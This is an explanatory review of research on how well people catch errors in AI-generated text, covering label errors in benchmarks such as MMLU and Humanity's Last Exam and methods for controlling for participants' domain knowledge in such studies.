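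One FACTS question asks for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after an unnamed Danish musician and 60 years after an unnamed Danish producer. Hardly anyone could answer this from memory. People who scored 80% on such questions had almost certainly searched the web or asked another AI, although the researchers don't know what they used. The AI assistants in the experiment had no web search. A list of ready-made answers may therefore have discouraged people from searches that would have found the right answer.

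Without AI help, only one of three raters found the director, Nicolas Winding Refn, after almost ten minutes. The three raters who worked through Gemini's smaller questions each started from a different suggested fact and named a different wrong director.

Giving people the items on which an AI is unsure also worked less well than it had for Jain and colleagues. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

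### Search skill and time

Open-book designs reduce the problem of missing knowledge but don't remove it, because people can still misread what they find. In the study by Si and colleagues, people sometimes misjudged claims even when they had both passages and a correct explanation. They had misread the evidence in 38% of these cases, and in another 29% the evidence was insufficient and they had to guess. One participant called the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times true after finding a couple of tours in the passages and nothing about eleven.

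The search terms also affect what evidence turns up. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, the algorithm that selected three paragraphs for each answer used the AI's answer as part of its query, so a wrong answer steered the selection toward paragraphs that shared words with the error. People do something similar when they paste a chatbot's sentence into a search engine. Aslett and colleagues (2024), cited by Nahar and colleagues, found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make it seem more credible.

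More time does not guarantee a better judgement. Si and colleagues found almost no overall correlation between how long people took and how accurate they were (r = 0.10). Shi and colleagues found that AI help sometimes made people much slower but no more accurate. But a tight deadline can lower scores, as it may have in the three-minute reading task. Two groups with equal knowledge could therefore get different open-book scores if one had less time.

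### Knowing what to doubt

In most of these experiments, researchers asked people about every statement, but people using a chatbot outside a study have to decide when to be suspicious. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites an industry survey in which fewer than one in three users said they verified AI-generated content. It also cites another survey in which 66% of employees said they trusted AI output without checking it.

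In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatbot's design affects trust in false information. They told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was and whether people could verify its answer. Some participants had no way to verify it, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button to continue, and some could choose to click it.

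People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, according to a Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the verification button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to verify did so.

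People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so the group that had to click gives better evidence that verification itself lowers trust. The experiment also used only false information, so it can't show whether the button would have made people doubt true answers too.

People check much more often when checking is the task. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on claims, and they could click to open two evidence passages for each claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that discusses the experiment, reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three never opened any. Everyday users have less reason to check, and they usually don't have the relevant passages one click away.

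When people can't check everything, their prior knowledge affects what they choose to check. The statistics learners, for example, checked the chatbot only when it contradicted something they already believed. This means that m affects s in the formula, so prior knowledge still matters even when every fact is online.

An AI checker's confidence can help people choose which of its verdicts to review, but many of its errors may be in verdicts given with higher confidence. Jain and colleagues' checker had its lowest confidence on 280 sentences, 15% of their set. The reported accuracies imply that about 111 of its 236 wrong verdicts were on those sentences, so someone who reviewed only those would miss more than half of its mistakes.

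## Where the correct answers come from

To score a participant's verdict, researchers need to know whether the statement was false. They can write false statements themselves, or take what an AI wrote and have a person or a computer program check it. The choice affects which errors participants see and how many statements are mislabeled.

### Planted errors

A researcher who turns a true statement into a false one knows where the error is. She can show the true version to other participants, as in the experiment with edited TruthfulQA answers, and write a knowledge check about the fact she changed. She can also introduce as many errors as the study needs.

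The drawback of planted errors is that somebody chooses them, and they can involve facts that everybody knows. A model's own errors probably mostly involve obscure facts, like the film details in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, which participants are unlikely to know either. People may therefore catch many planted errors and still miss most of those they would meet in ordinary use.

Asking a model to insert an error can also produce a wrong label. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbots' answers to medical questions and wrote some of the prompts to introduce a factual error. In 35 sections of these answers, neither the human annotators nor GPT-5 marked the intended error. They may have missed it, or the chatbot may never have made it. A researcher who relied on the prompt would label all 35 sections false, even though some may contain no error.

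### Errors that models make by themselves

The easiest way to label a model's own errors is to compare its answers with an exam or textbook key and count any that differ as false. This works only for questions with one short answer, and it misses false sentences in the explanation of a correct answer. Keys also contain mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested AI models on statistics exams, found two wrong answers in the key to a 28-question high school exam.

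Expert panels can label free text, including advice that no answer key covers, but they label only the errors they notice. An error the panel misses counts as a true statement, so a participant who catches it is scored as raising a false alarm. The labeled errors are the more noticeable ones, so participants' hit rate will probably be too high.

Careful raters with a search engine depend less on memory. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators checked each claim from AI answers and recorded the passage that settled it, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. Two more annotators later relabelled 50 of the claims, and all the labels matched for 94% of them. Because these two were given the passage from the original judgement, they could correct a misreading but were unlikely to find contrary evidence elsewhere. Search also works poorly for claims that no source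 mentions, since they may be false or merely obscure.

Computers can check programs and many mathematical answers, but they make mistakes, especially when they compare expressions by their form. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines a physics problem in which GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The answer key gave √6P/18, which is the same quantity, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit. A program can also pass every test and still be wrong if the tests do not cover the case that fails, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

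### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong at random, and that a participant judges a share a of the statements correctly. The participant gets credit for correct judgements where the label is right, and for mistaken ones where the label is wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.9 and e = 0.1, this gives a measured accuracy of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The loss is e(2a − 1), so it grows with the participant's true accuracy. Someone who guesses at random loses nothing, because a random guess is as likely to match a wrong label as a right one.

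| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

Wrong labels can hide an expert advantage. If experts are right 90% of the time and lay people 60%, the true gap is 30 percentage points, but a study with 10% of its labels wrong would measure a gap of 24. It would need nearly twice as many judgements to detect the gap with the same confidence as a study with correct labels. When the true gap is small, label errors can determine which group scores higher. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) makes the same argument about AI systems whose scores are within a point of each other.

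A researcher who knows the error rate can undo the damage. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula for human graders who wrongly accept and wrongly reject answers at different rates. If the two rates are equal, it reduces to

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

which turns 82% back into 90%. This works only if the label errors are unrelated to the participants' own mistakes. Suppose that the wrong labels all repeat a popular misconception, which 90% of lay people share and only 10% of experts do. The experts still score 82%, but the lay people now score 63%, and the measured gap shrinks to 19 points. The bias can also run the other way, if the experts who set the labels share a mistaken belief with the experts who take the test.

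Errors in the answer key also affect knowledge checks, which usually use the same key as the main task. If the key is wrong, participants who know the correct answer fail the check and those who share the mistake pass.

Wrong exam keys distort results more when the AI is good. Suppose that 5% of the keys to 1,000 questions are wrong, and that the AI's answers never match a wrong key. A weak model that is right on 600 questions makes 400 real errors, and 30 of its right answers are also marked as errors. A strong model that is right on 980 makes 20 real errors, and 49 of its right answers are marked as errors. A participant with perfect judgement would have a measured hit rate of 93% on the weak model's supposed errors and 29% on the strong model's. A researcher who didn't know that some keys were wrong might conclude that the strong model's errors were much harder to spot.

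### Audits of well-known question sets

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) examines errors in MMLU, the test from which Steyvers and colleagues took their questions. Fourteen experts re-examined 5,700 questions, and the paper estimates that 6.49% of the full set contains an error. The share with a wrong answer key is lower, because the errors also include unclear wording and questions with more than one correct option. The error rate varies greatly by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions checked had a problem, and in about a third the key was wrong. For one virology question, the answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

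Errors at this rate cannot explain the poor detection that Steyvers and colleagues found. If the labels were evenly split between true and false, and 6.49% of them were wrong at random, a true AUC of 0.60 would be measured as about 0.59.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions, has more serious problems. Specialists submitted the questions, which went forward only if leading AI models failed them (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. This filter raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models solve 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 bad ones, so 21% of the remaining keys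 are wrong.

Several groups have since checked HLE. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed and repaired the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine the physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt.

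| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Sample from all subjects | Experts disputed 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disputed about 18% |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 27% passed unchanged, 46% needed revision, 28% remained uncertain |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 physics questions | At least 43% defective |

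The figures differ partly because the auditors counted different things. Phan and colleagues report that their 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to dispute a question. The revisions by Zhai and colleagues include corrections to faulty explanations of correct answers, which do not affect scores. In mathematics, for example, about 60% of the questions that failed the initial check had correct answers. The physicists' 43% includes questions with missing assumptions as well as questions with wrong answer keys.

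Correcting the questions changed the models' scores substantially. On items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues had revised, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. AI models helped with the verification, which may have biased some revisions in the models' favour, although experts made the final decisions.

Ansari and colleagues identified the causes of 308 supposed model errors across six sets of physics questions. The question or answer key was at fault in 194 cases, the grader in 95, and the model in only 19. For HLE's physics questions, the model was at fault in 8 of 98 cases. A detection study that used these answers as its false statements would have penalised participants mainly for recognising correct physics. The HLE physics audit covered only answers that the grader had rejected, so it could not find wrong answers that matched a wrong key.

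An answer key can still be right when the models agree on a different answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an audit that flagged cybersecurity questions if at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave another. An automated check against official sources found the key wrong for 23.8% of about 1,000 flagged questions, and right for 65.4%.

### When closer checking favours the AI

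Human raters may miss most of the errors in an AI's text, and an AI checker that finds those errors then appears to raise false alarms. Cecil and Freedman show that this effect can be large. Their annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers, who marked errors in AI answers section by section. GPT-5 then searched the same answers for errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed the sections where the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

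| Labels used as the standard | Share of GPT-5's flags that were correct | Share of errors GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Sections on which all annotators agreed | 2% | 83% |
| With review by medical experts | 90% | 71% |
| With review by fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |

GPT-5's flags were the same in each row. An individual annotator found only 20 to 21% of the errors in the reviewed labels, and all three groups of annotators did poorly. The 83% figure is based on only six sections that the annotators had unanimously marked as wrong.

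The reviewed labels probably overstate GPT-5's accuracy, since its flags helped decide which sections the reviewers saw. Text containing an error that nobody flagged still counts as correct. The reviewers also read GPT-5's comments before they reached a verdict, and a persuasive comment may have swayed them. But the medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgements, which they made before seeing any comments. New runs of GPT-5, and runs of Gemini, agreed less with the labels but still found far more errors than a single annotator did.

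Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, an existing set of expert-annotated medical answers. Medical experts reviewed sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original annotators had not, and judged that 78% of them contained an error. Some of these errors were outside what the original annotators were looking for, such as a remark about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could have caused harm, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

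AI checkers can also mark too many claims as unsupported. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people labelled claims without seeing an automatic checker's verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A researcher who treated every "unsupported" claim as false would have mislabelled about a third of them.

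A common compromise is to have AI flag suspect labels and let people decide. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the researchers reviewed the AI's reasoning on possibly mislabelled or ambiguous claims. These decisions also need checking. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), a blind review of 90 labels from an audit of software security tasks found two that wrongly indicated a problem and no other errors.

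### When experts disagree or know less than the AI

Researchers often report how far their raters agree, but raters can agree on a false label. Cecil and Freedman's annotators agreed on 85% of their paired judgements but missed most of the errors. When they agreed, it was nearly always that a section contained no error.

Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, which subtract the agreement expected by chance, also need careful interpretation. When two medical experts reviewed the same disputed section, they agreed 81% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.05. The experts called about 89% of the sections wrong. Two people doing so at random would agree 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 80% of the time, so the experts agreed barely more often than expected by chance. A low alpha can mean that experts are guessing or that nearly all the items are of one kind, and it does not show which expert is right.

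Adjudication, in which somebody reviews a disagreement and decides, works best if the answer depends on evidence that one side has missed. In their audit of HLE, Phan and colleagues found cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Adjudication works less well if experts interpret the same evidence differently. Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions marked as uncertain for reasons including unresolved disagreement and a lack of the right expertise. Leaving uncertain items out of a detection score avoids false precision but limits the score to the easier cases.

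An expert may be able to check an AI's answer even if they could not have produced it. A physicist can follow a derivation line by line, or substitute a solution back into the equation. This helps when a claim comes with steps that can be checked, but it does little when an AI says, without giving its reasoning, that a compound will be toxic.

Researchers can check a prediction, such as whether a bill will pass by June or a compound will prove toxic in a trial, by waiting for the outcome. The answer then doesn't depend on what experts believed, but the researchers must write down in advance what would count as the prediction coming true. Waiting is slow, and one outcome does not settle a claim about probability or cause. If a patient recovers after taking a drug, nobody observes what would have happened without it, and only a trial with many patients can estimate the drug's effect.

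Formal proof can settle mathematical claims that no available expert could judge unaided, and claims that a program meets a precise specification. A computer checks each step, so the label does not depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original sentence. *Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematical texts into formal language, includes a theorem from a textbook that assumes finite dimension throughout. The theorem does not repeat this assumption, though part of the theorem can fail without it. Experts had accepted the formal version by relying on the rest of the book.

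## How to control for domain expertise in a study

Correct labels show which false statements participants missed, but not whether they knew enough to catch them. Before writing any statements, researchers have to plan how they will distinguish participants who lacked the relevant knowledge from those who had it but didn't use it. Memory research, survey experiments and studies of AI advice offer methods for this, but none of the experiments on AI text described so far combines them all.

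### Deciding what to estimate

| Target | What participants may use | Knowledge check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided ability | Memory only | Optional | Hit and false-alarm rates over all statements |
| Use of existing knowledge | Memory only | Essential | Conditional detection rate |
| Real-world checking | Whatever they normally use | Helps to explain the result | Share of errors caught, and how often people checked |

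The design depends largely on what the study is meant to measure. A study of how people check AI text in the real world shouldn't ask them to judge every sentence, because asking prompts them to check. If the study is meant to measure what people already know, it has to keep them from searching, or it will also measure what they can find.

Measuring whether participants use what they already know takes the most elaborate design. Suppose researchers want to test this with biologists and historians reading AI answers.

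### Matched statements and a control group

The researchers write 80 pairs of statements, 40 about biology and 40 about history. The true and false statements in each pair differ only in the fact at issue, such as whether the prospectors of 1849 went to California for gold or silver. Each participant judges 40 statements, 20 from each field, and is randomly shown either the true or the false version of each.

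When the true and false versions of a statement are matched in length and tone, participants can't use those cues to identify the false one. In the edited answers about the colour of the sun, the word "surprisingly" may have been such a cue. Participants also need the same fact to judge either version, so they should know as much, on average, about the true statements as about the false ones. Schmidt and Heck couldn't choose between their models of repeated statements because participants' knowledge of the true and false statements was unequal.

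To keep the errors realistic, researchers can start from mistakes a model made on its own and correct only the wrong detail to get the true version. Specialists should check both versions, since wrong labels can hide an expert advantage.

The answers of a control group that reads no AI text show how much biologists and historians know about each field. Researchers can also compare them with the other participants' answers to find out whether the AI text changed what those participants know.

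### Making everyone an expert on half the items

A study that compares biologists with the general public on biology alone can't separate the effects of knowledge from those of education, carefulness and practice at reading technical text. A crossed design avoids much of this problem by having specialists from two fields judge statements from both. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) used this design with graduate students in biology and history, who watched for errors while answering questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?"

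The students missed fewer errors in their own field. They still missed some, even when the researchers had bolded and underlined the errors, so the students had probably not just skipped over the words.

Some invented detection rates show how the comparison works:

| Errors caught | Biology | History |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 80% | 60% |
| Historians | 50% | 70% |

Averaged over the two groups, people catch 75% of errors in their own field and 55% in the other, an own-field advantage of 20 percentage points. This advantage would stay about the same if biology errors were harder for everyone, or if historians were less careful in general, because both of their rates would fall by a similar amount.

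A study that tests only one group of experts can't separate the effect of expertise from differences in how hard the statements are. In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, physicists judged 88.4% of physics statements and 83.0% of biology statements correctly. This small gap understates the effect of expertise if the biology statements were easier, and overstates it if they were harder. Testing biologists on the same statements would have helped to settle this.

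Experts' advantage in their own field doesn't show whether they know more of the facts or make better use of the facts they know. It may also partly reflect greater interest in the subject. A biologist won't know every fact in the biology statements, so researchers still need to test participants' knowledge of each statement.

### "Don't know", base rates and pay

A "don't know" option gives participants an alternative to guessing, but they use it too rarely for it to replace a knowledge check. The students in Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment probably lacked about 30% of the facts, yet they chose "don't know" for only 8% of the questions. In a later experiment, students could win or lose 30 cents on each answer, and skipping a question did not affect their winnings. They skipped 10.5% of the questions, compared with 9% in an unpaid group, a difference that was not statistically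 significant.

Researchers can ask anyone who answers "don't know" which way they lean. They can then report the share of "don't know" answers and still calculate d′ from a complete set of verdicts.

The payment scheme determines how sure a participant should be before answering. If a right answer earns G, a wrong one costs L and "don't know" pays nothing, answering pays off on average when the chance of being right exceeds

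L / (G + L)

If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, participants gain on average by answering whenever they are more than 50% confident, so even a slight hunch is enough to answer a true-or-false question. If a wrong answer costs three times what a right one earns, they need to be more than 75% confident. All groups should get the same payment scheme, and the knowledge check should pay as much as the main task, or participants may try harder at one than at the other.

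Paying participants doesn't reduce inattention much. With the 30-cent stakes, students missed 8.1 out of 20 errors instead of 9.6, a 16% reduction. Pay can also tempt people to look up answers. Speckmann and Unkelbach discarded responses in their online experiment that were unusually slow for the participant who gave them, partly to remove suspected searches. Steyvers and colleagues didn't ask participants for their own answers to short-answer questions because they feared that participants would look up the answers.

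The share of false statements needs to be the same for every group and field. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found that people were better at catching errors when errors were more common. If 30% of the biology statements were false but 50% of the history statements were, part of any difference in detection between the fields could come from those unequal shares.

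Putting errors in half of the items is practical for the biologists and historians, because it gives each of them 20 errors to catch. An error rate of 10% might be closer to ordinary use, but each person would then see only four errors and would know the relevant fact for perhaps two of them. Researchers can study how people behave when errors are rare by giving a separate, larger group items with a low error rate.

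### Testing knowledge before the task

If participants take a knowledge check before the main task, the AI text can't influence their answers, but the check can change how they read that text. Many studies of AI advice use an extreme version, in which people answer each question immediately before they see the AI's answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses these first answers to calculate how often people keep a correct answer when the AI gives a wrong one. Some of the correct first answers will be guesses, as with the baseline verdicts used by Zhu and colleagues.

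People seem harder to sway when they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-ray images of dogs. Some saw the AI's verdicts from the start, while others saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnoses. A study that collects first answers this way may therefore overestimate how well people hold on to their knowledge in ordinary use.

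Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested a related worry on a much larger scale in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, varying the design of six well-known political science experiments with 13,163 participants. Their title indicates that they favour measuring the outcome both before and after the treatment in most cases. That is reassuring about early questions in general, but less so about knowledge checks. Unlike a question about someone's political views, a question about what the prospectors were looking for reveals what the experimenter will later falsify.

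Testing what participants know before they read the text can alert them to the claims being studied. Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving a gap between the test and the reading, and by hiding the relevant questions among many others. *Creating illusions of knowledge* used a gap of two weeks.

### Testing knowledge after the task

A knowledge check after the task can't alert participants to the errors, but it can hide cases where they knew the answer but didn't use it. Bottoms and colleagues found that people who overlooked an error were more likely to give that error as an answer on a later test, and concluded that the usual analyses probably underestimate the Moses illusion.

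For example, suppose 100 people know a fact, and 60 of them catch a false statement about it. Of the 40 who miss it, 20 then repeat the falsehood in the knowledge check. The researchers count 80 people as knowing the fact and report that 60 of these 80, or 75%, caught the error, when the true rate is 60%.

This can also distort the estimated effect of a warning. If a warning raises the number who catch the error to 80, and half of the 20 who miss it repeat the falsehood, the measured rate is 80 out of 90, or 89%. The warning would seem to add 14 percentage points when it actually added 20.

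*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains that random assignment makes two groups comparable, but sorting people by something the treatment may have changed makes the groups different again. The resulting bias can be any size and in either direction. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 had sorted people, excluded them or adjusted the analysis using such a variable.

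True statements cause the opposite error, because people learn facts from them and then feel they knew those facts all along. Asking people to ignore what they just learned doesn't fully work. In *The Illusory-Knowledge Effect*, Begg, Robertson and colleagues (1996) had people study facts and then take a general knowledge test. People told to write only the answers they would have known without studying wrote about 20% too many, while those told to write only the answers they had learned in the experiment wrote about the right number. Researchers should therefore ask participants which answers they learned during the study, not which ones they already knew.

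*The Effects of Recent Exposure on General-knowledge Estimation* found that people also claim prior knowledge of false facts they have just read. Someone who accepts the statement about silver may later insist they always thought it was silver, so their account can't show that the AI text misled them.

### Testing parallel facts, and combining the methods

Researchers can avoid both problems by testing participants on other facts of similar difficulty. A historian who gets 60% of these parallel questions right probably knows about 60% of the facts behind the history statements. But the test doesn't show which ones, so researchers can't tell which of her misses she could have avoided. Parallel questions therefore work well for checking that two groups have similar knowledge, but not for calculating a conditional detection rate.

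| Knowledge check | What goes wrong | Likely effect on the conditional detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the task | The questions alert participants or commit them to an answer | Too high |
| After the task | Falsehoods that participants missed replace correct answers | Too high |
| On parallel facts | The check misses the exact fact | Can't be calculated item by item |

Checking participants' knowledge either before or after the task thus tends to make them look better at using it than they are. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse the trade-off between the two timings and include a design that randomly assigns when each participant is checked. They calculate the range of effects consistent with the data and show how further assumptions narrow it. One such assumption might be that an early check never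 makes people less alert.

Half of the biologists and historians could take the knowledge check two weeks before the task, and the other half afterwards. If those who took it early catch more errors, the check probably alerted them. If people who read false versions do worse on the late check than the control group, the falsehoods have probably displaced some of what they knew.

### What lucky guesses do to the result

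How researchers test participants' knowledge matters, as well as when. Suppose participants know 30% of the facts, and catch 82% of errors when they know the fact and 40% when they don't. The researchers test knowledge with four-option questions and count a fact as known whenever the answer is right, even if the participant guessed.

People who don't know an answer still pick the right option a quarter of the time. The share of items in the "known" group is therefore

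0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.475

More than a third of these items are lucky guesses, on which people catch only 40% of errors. The measured detection rate for "known" items is

(0.30 × 0.82 + 0.175 × 0.40) / 0.475 = 0.665

The measured rate is 66.5% instead of the true 82%. Under the simple model from the first section, the researchers would conclude that people use 44% of what they know, when the real figure is 70%.

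The distortion is smaller for people who know more. If experts know 80% of the facts and, like lay people, catch 82% of the errors in the facts they know, the same check gives them a measured rate of 79.5%. The researchers would wrongly find that experts use their knowledge 13 percentage points better than lay people.

Several changes to the check reduce the problem for the lay group:

| Check | Items counted as known | Lucky guesses among them | Measured detection rate |
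|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 47.5% | 37% | 66.5% |
| With "don't know", which half of those without the fact choose | 38.8% | 23% | 72.5% |
| Counting only confident right answers | 28.8% | 6% | 79.4% |
| Open answers | 31.4% | 4% | 80.1% |
| Perfect check | 30.0% | 0% | 82.0% |

The third row assumes that people are confident about 90% of the answers they know and 10% of their lucky guesses. The fourth assumes that people who don't know the fact answer an open question correctly 2% of the time. Counting only confident answers can overstate how well people use the rest of their knowledge, because facts they are sure of may also come to mind more easily while they read. Someone who would have recognised that "silver" was wrong can fail an open question because they can't recall "gold".

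In their second experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach checked participants' knowledge with open questions after the main task, and participants answered 73.2% correctly. Excluding the facts that people didn't know lowered the share of missed errors only from 54% to 52%. Lack of knowledge therefore explained very little of the illusion, at least with these questions. Because the knowledge check came last, the 52% may be too low.

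Someone who gets the check wrong by picking "silver" may be guessing or may firmly believe that answer. If the options include the false version of each statement and participants rate their confidence, researchers can count confident wrong answers separately, as misconceptions.

### A regression for the verdicts

Researchers could calculate a conditional detection rate for each participant, but it would be very imprecise. A biologist who knows 30% of the history facts would see only about three false history statements whose fact she knew. A mixed-effects logistic regression uses all the verdicts together while allowing for differences between people and between statements. For participant i and statement j, it can take this form:

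log-odds of answering "false" = β₀ + β₁F + β₂K + β₃FK + aᵢ + bᵢF + sⱼ + tⱼF

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). F is 1 if the participant saw the false version and 0 if they saw the true one. K is 1 if the participant knew the fact and 0 otherwise.

In the lay group from the example, people who don't know a fact call both versions false 40% of the time. People who know it call the false version false 82% of the time and the true version 12% of the time. These rates give the following coefficients for an average participant and statement:

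| Term | What it estimates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Tendency to doubt true statements without knowing the fact | −0.41 |
| β₁ | Ability to tell false from true without knowing the fact, for example from tone | 0 |
| β₂ | How much knowing the fact changes doubt about true statements | −1.59 |
| β₃ | How much knowing the fact improves the ability to tell false from true | 3.51 |

The interaction, β₃, is the most important term for a study of existing knowledge. A β₁ well above zero would mean that people catch errors through cues that don't require knowing the fact. The flawed four-option check would lower the estimate of β₃ from 3.51 to 1.93, and a larger sample would not correct this. In a probit model, which replaces log-odds with the z function, β₁ is d′ for unknown facts and β₁ + β₃ is d′ for known ones.

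The remaining terms are random effects, which describe how individual participants and statements differ from the average. Some participants are more skeptical of all statements (aᵢ), and some are better at telling false from true (bᵢ). Some statements sound implausible even when they are true (sⱼ), and some errors are easier to catch (tⱼ). Without these terms, the model would treat 40 verdicts from one person as if 40 people had given them, and the results would look more certain than they are.

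Researchers can test whether expertise helps beyond knowledge of the particular facts by adding a term for statements from the participant's own field and that term's interaction with F. They can test whether a warning makes people use what they know by adding the warning and its interactions with F and K.

Those interactions need careful interpretation because researchers randomly assign the warning but not the knowledge. Even if the warning helps only with facts people already know, teaching them more facts might not make it work better, since people who know a fact may also be more interested in the subject or more confident. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (Bansak, 2017) explains when such data support a causal claim about knowledge and how to adjust for other differences between people. A more direct test is to teach each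 participant a random half of the facts beforehand.

### Why the number of statements matters

If detection rates vary between statements with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the choice of statements alone gives the average rate a standard error of 20/√n percentage points, where n is the number of statements.

| False statements | Standard error from the choice of statements |
|---|---|
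| 2 | 14 points |
| 10 | 6 points |
| 40 | 3 points |
| 100 | 2 points |

Adding participants doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few errors. If a thousand people judged ten errors, the study would measure detection of those ten precisely but still give only a rough estimate for errors in general. The engineering students' 92% hit rate is based on two wrong solutions and could easily have been quite different with two others. Steyvers and colleagues handled this better by using a pool of about 350 questions.

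Results from even a large pool apply only to the kind of statement it represents. If researchers write all 80 pairs from textbooks, they can't use the regression to estimate how well biologists catch the errors a chatbot makes about recent research.

### Whether to control for knowledge at all

A good objection to controlling for domain expertise is that people often ask a chatbot about something because they don't know the answer. A patient who asks about a drug interaction doesn't know the fact she would need to spot an error, and a wrong answer does her the same harm whether she lacked that fact or overlooked it. On this view, an experiment that excludes facts participants don't know removes the most common reason people believe false answers, and its results apply to readers who are rare in practice.

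If a study aims to estimate how many errors people will believe, researchers should use the pooled hit rate and not control for participants' knowledge. But they should also recruit people who resemble the users they care about and use questions that those users ask. An online panel answering professional law questions doesn't represent lawyers who use AI to draft contracts, or tenants who ask about their own leases.

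Researchers need the conditional rate to decide how to reduce misses and to support any claim that people are gullible or inattentive. A person can accept a false answer about an obscure enzyme without being either.

Reporting the rates for known and unknown facts separately also helps to predict results for other groups:

pooled hit rate = share known × rate for known facts + share unknown × rate for unknown facts

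If participants catch 82% of errors about facts they know and 40% of errors about facts they don't, a group that knows 30% of the facts would catch 53% of errors, and one that knows 80% would catch 74%. Researchers can't make these predictions from a pooled rate alone. The predictions assume that both groups use their knowledge equally well and respond to cues in the same way, which a crossed study can test.

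Even a perfectly measured conditional rate doesn't show how many misses were unreasonable. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's decisions with the best possible decisions given their own predictions and the AI's recommendations. If a historian is 70% sure of a date and the AI is right 95% of the time on such questions, she should usually accept its answer. She will then sometimes give up a correct date for a wrong one, and researchers using a knowledge check would count this as a failure to use what she knew. Researchers can separate these cases from carelessness by recording how sure participants are and telling them how often the AI is right.
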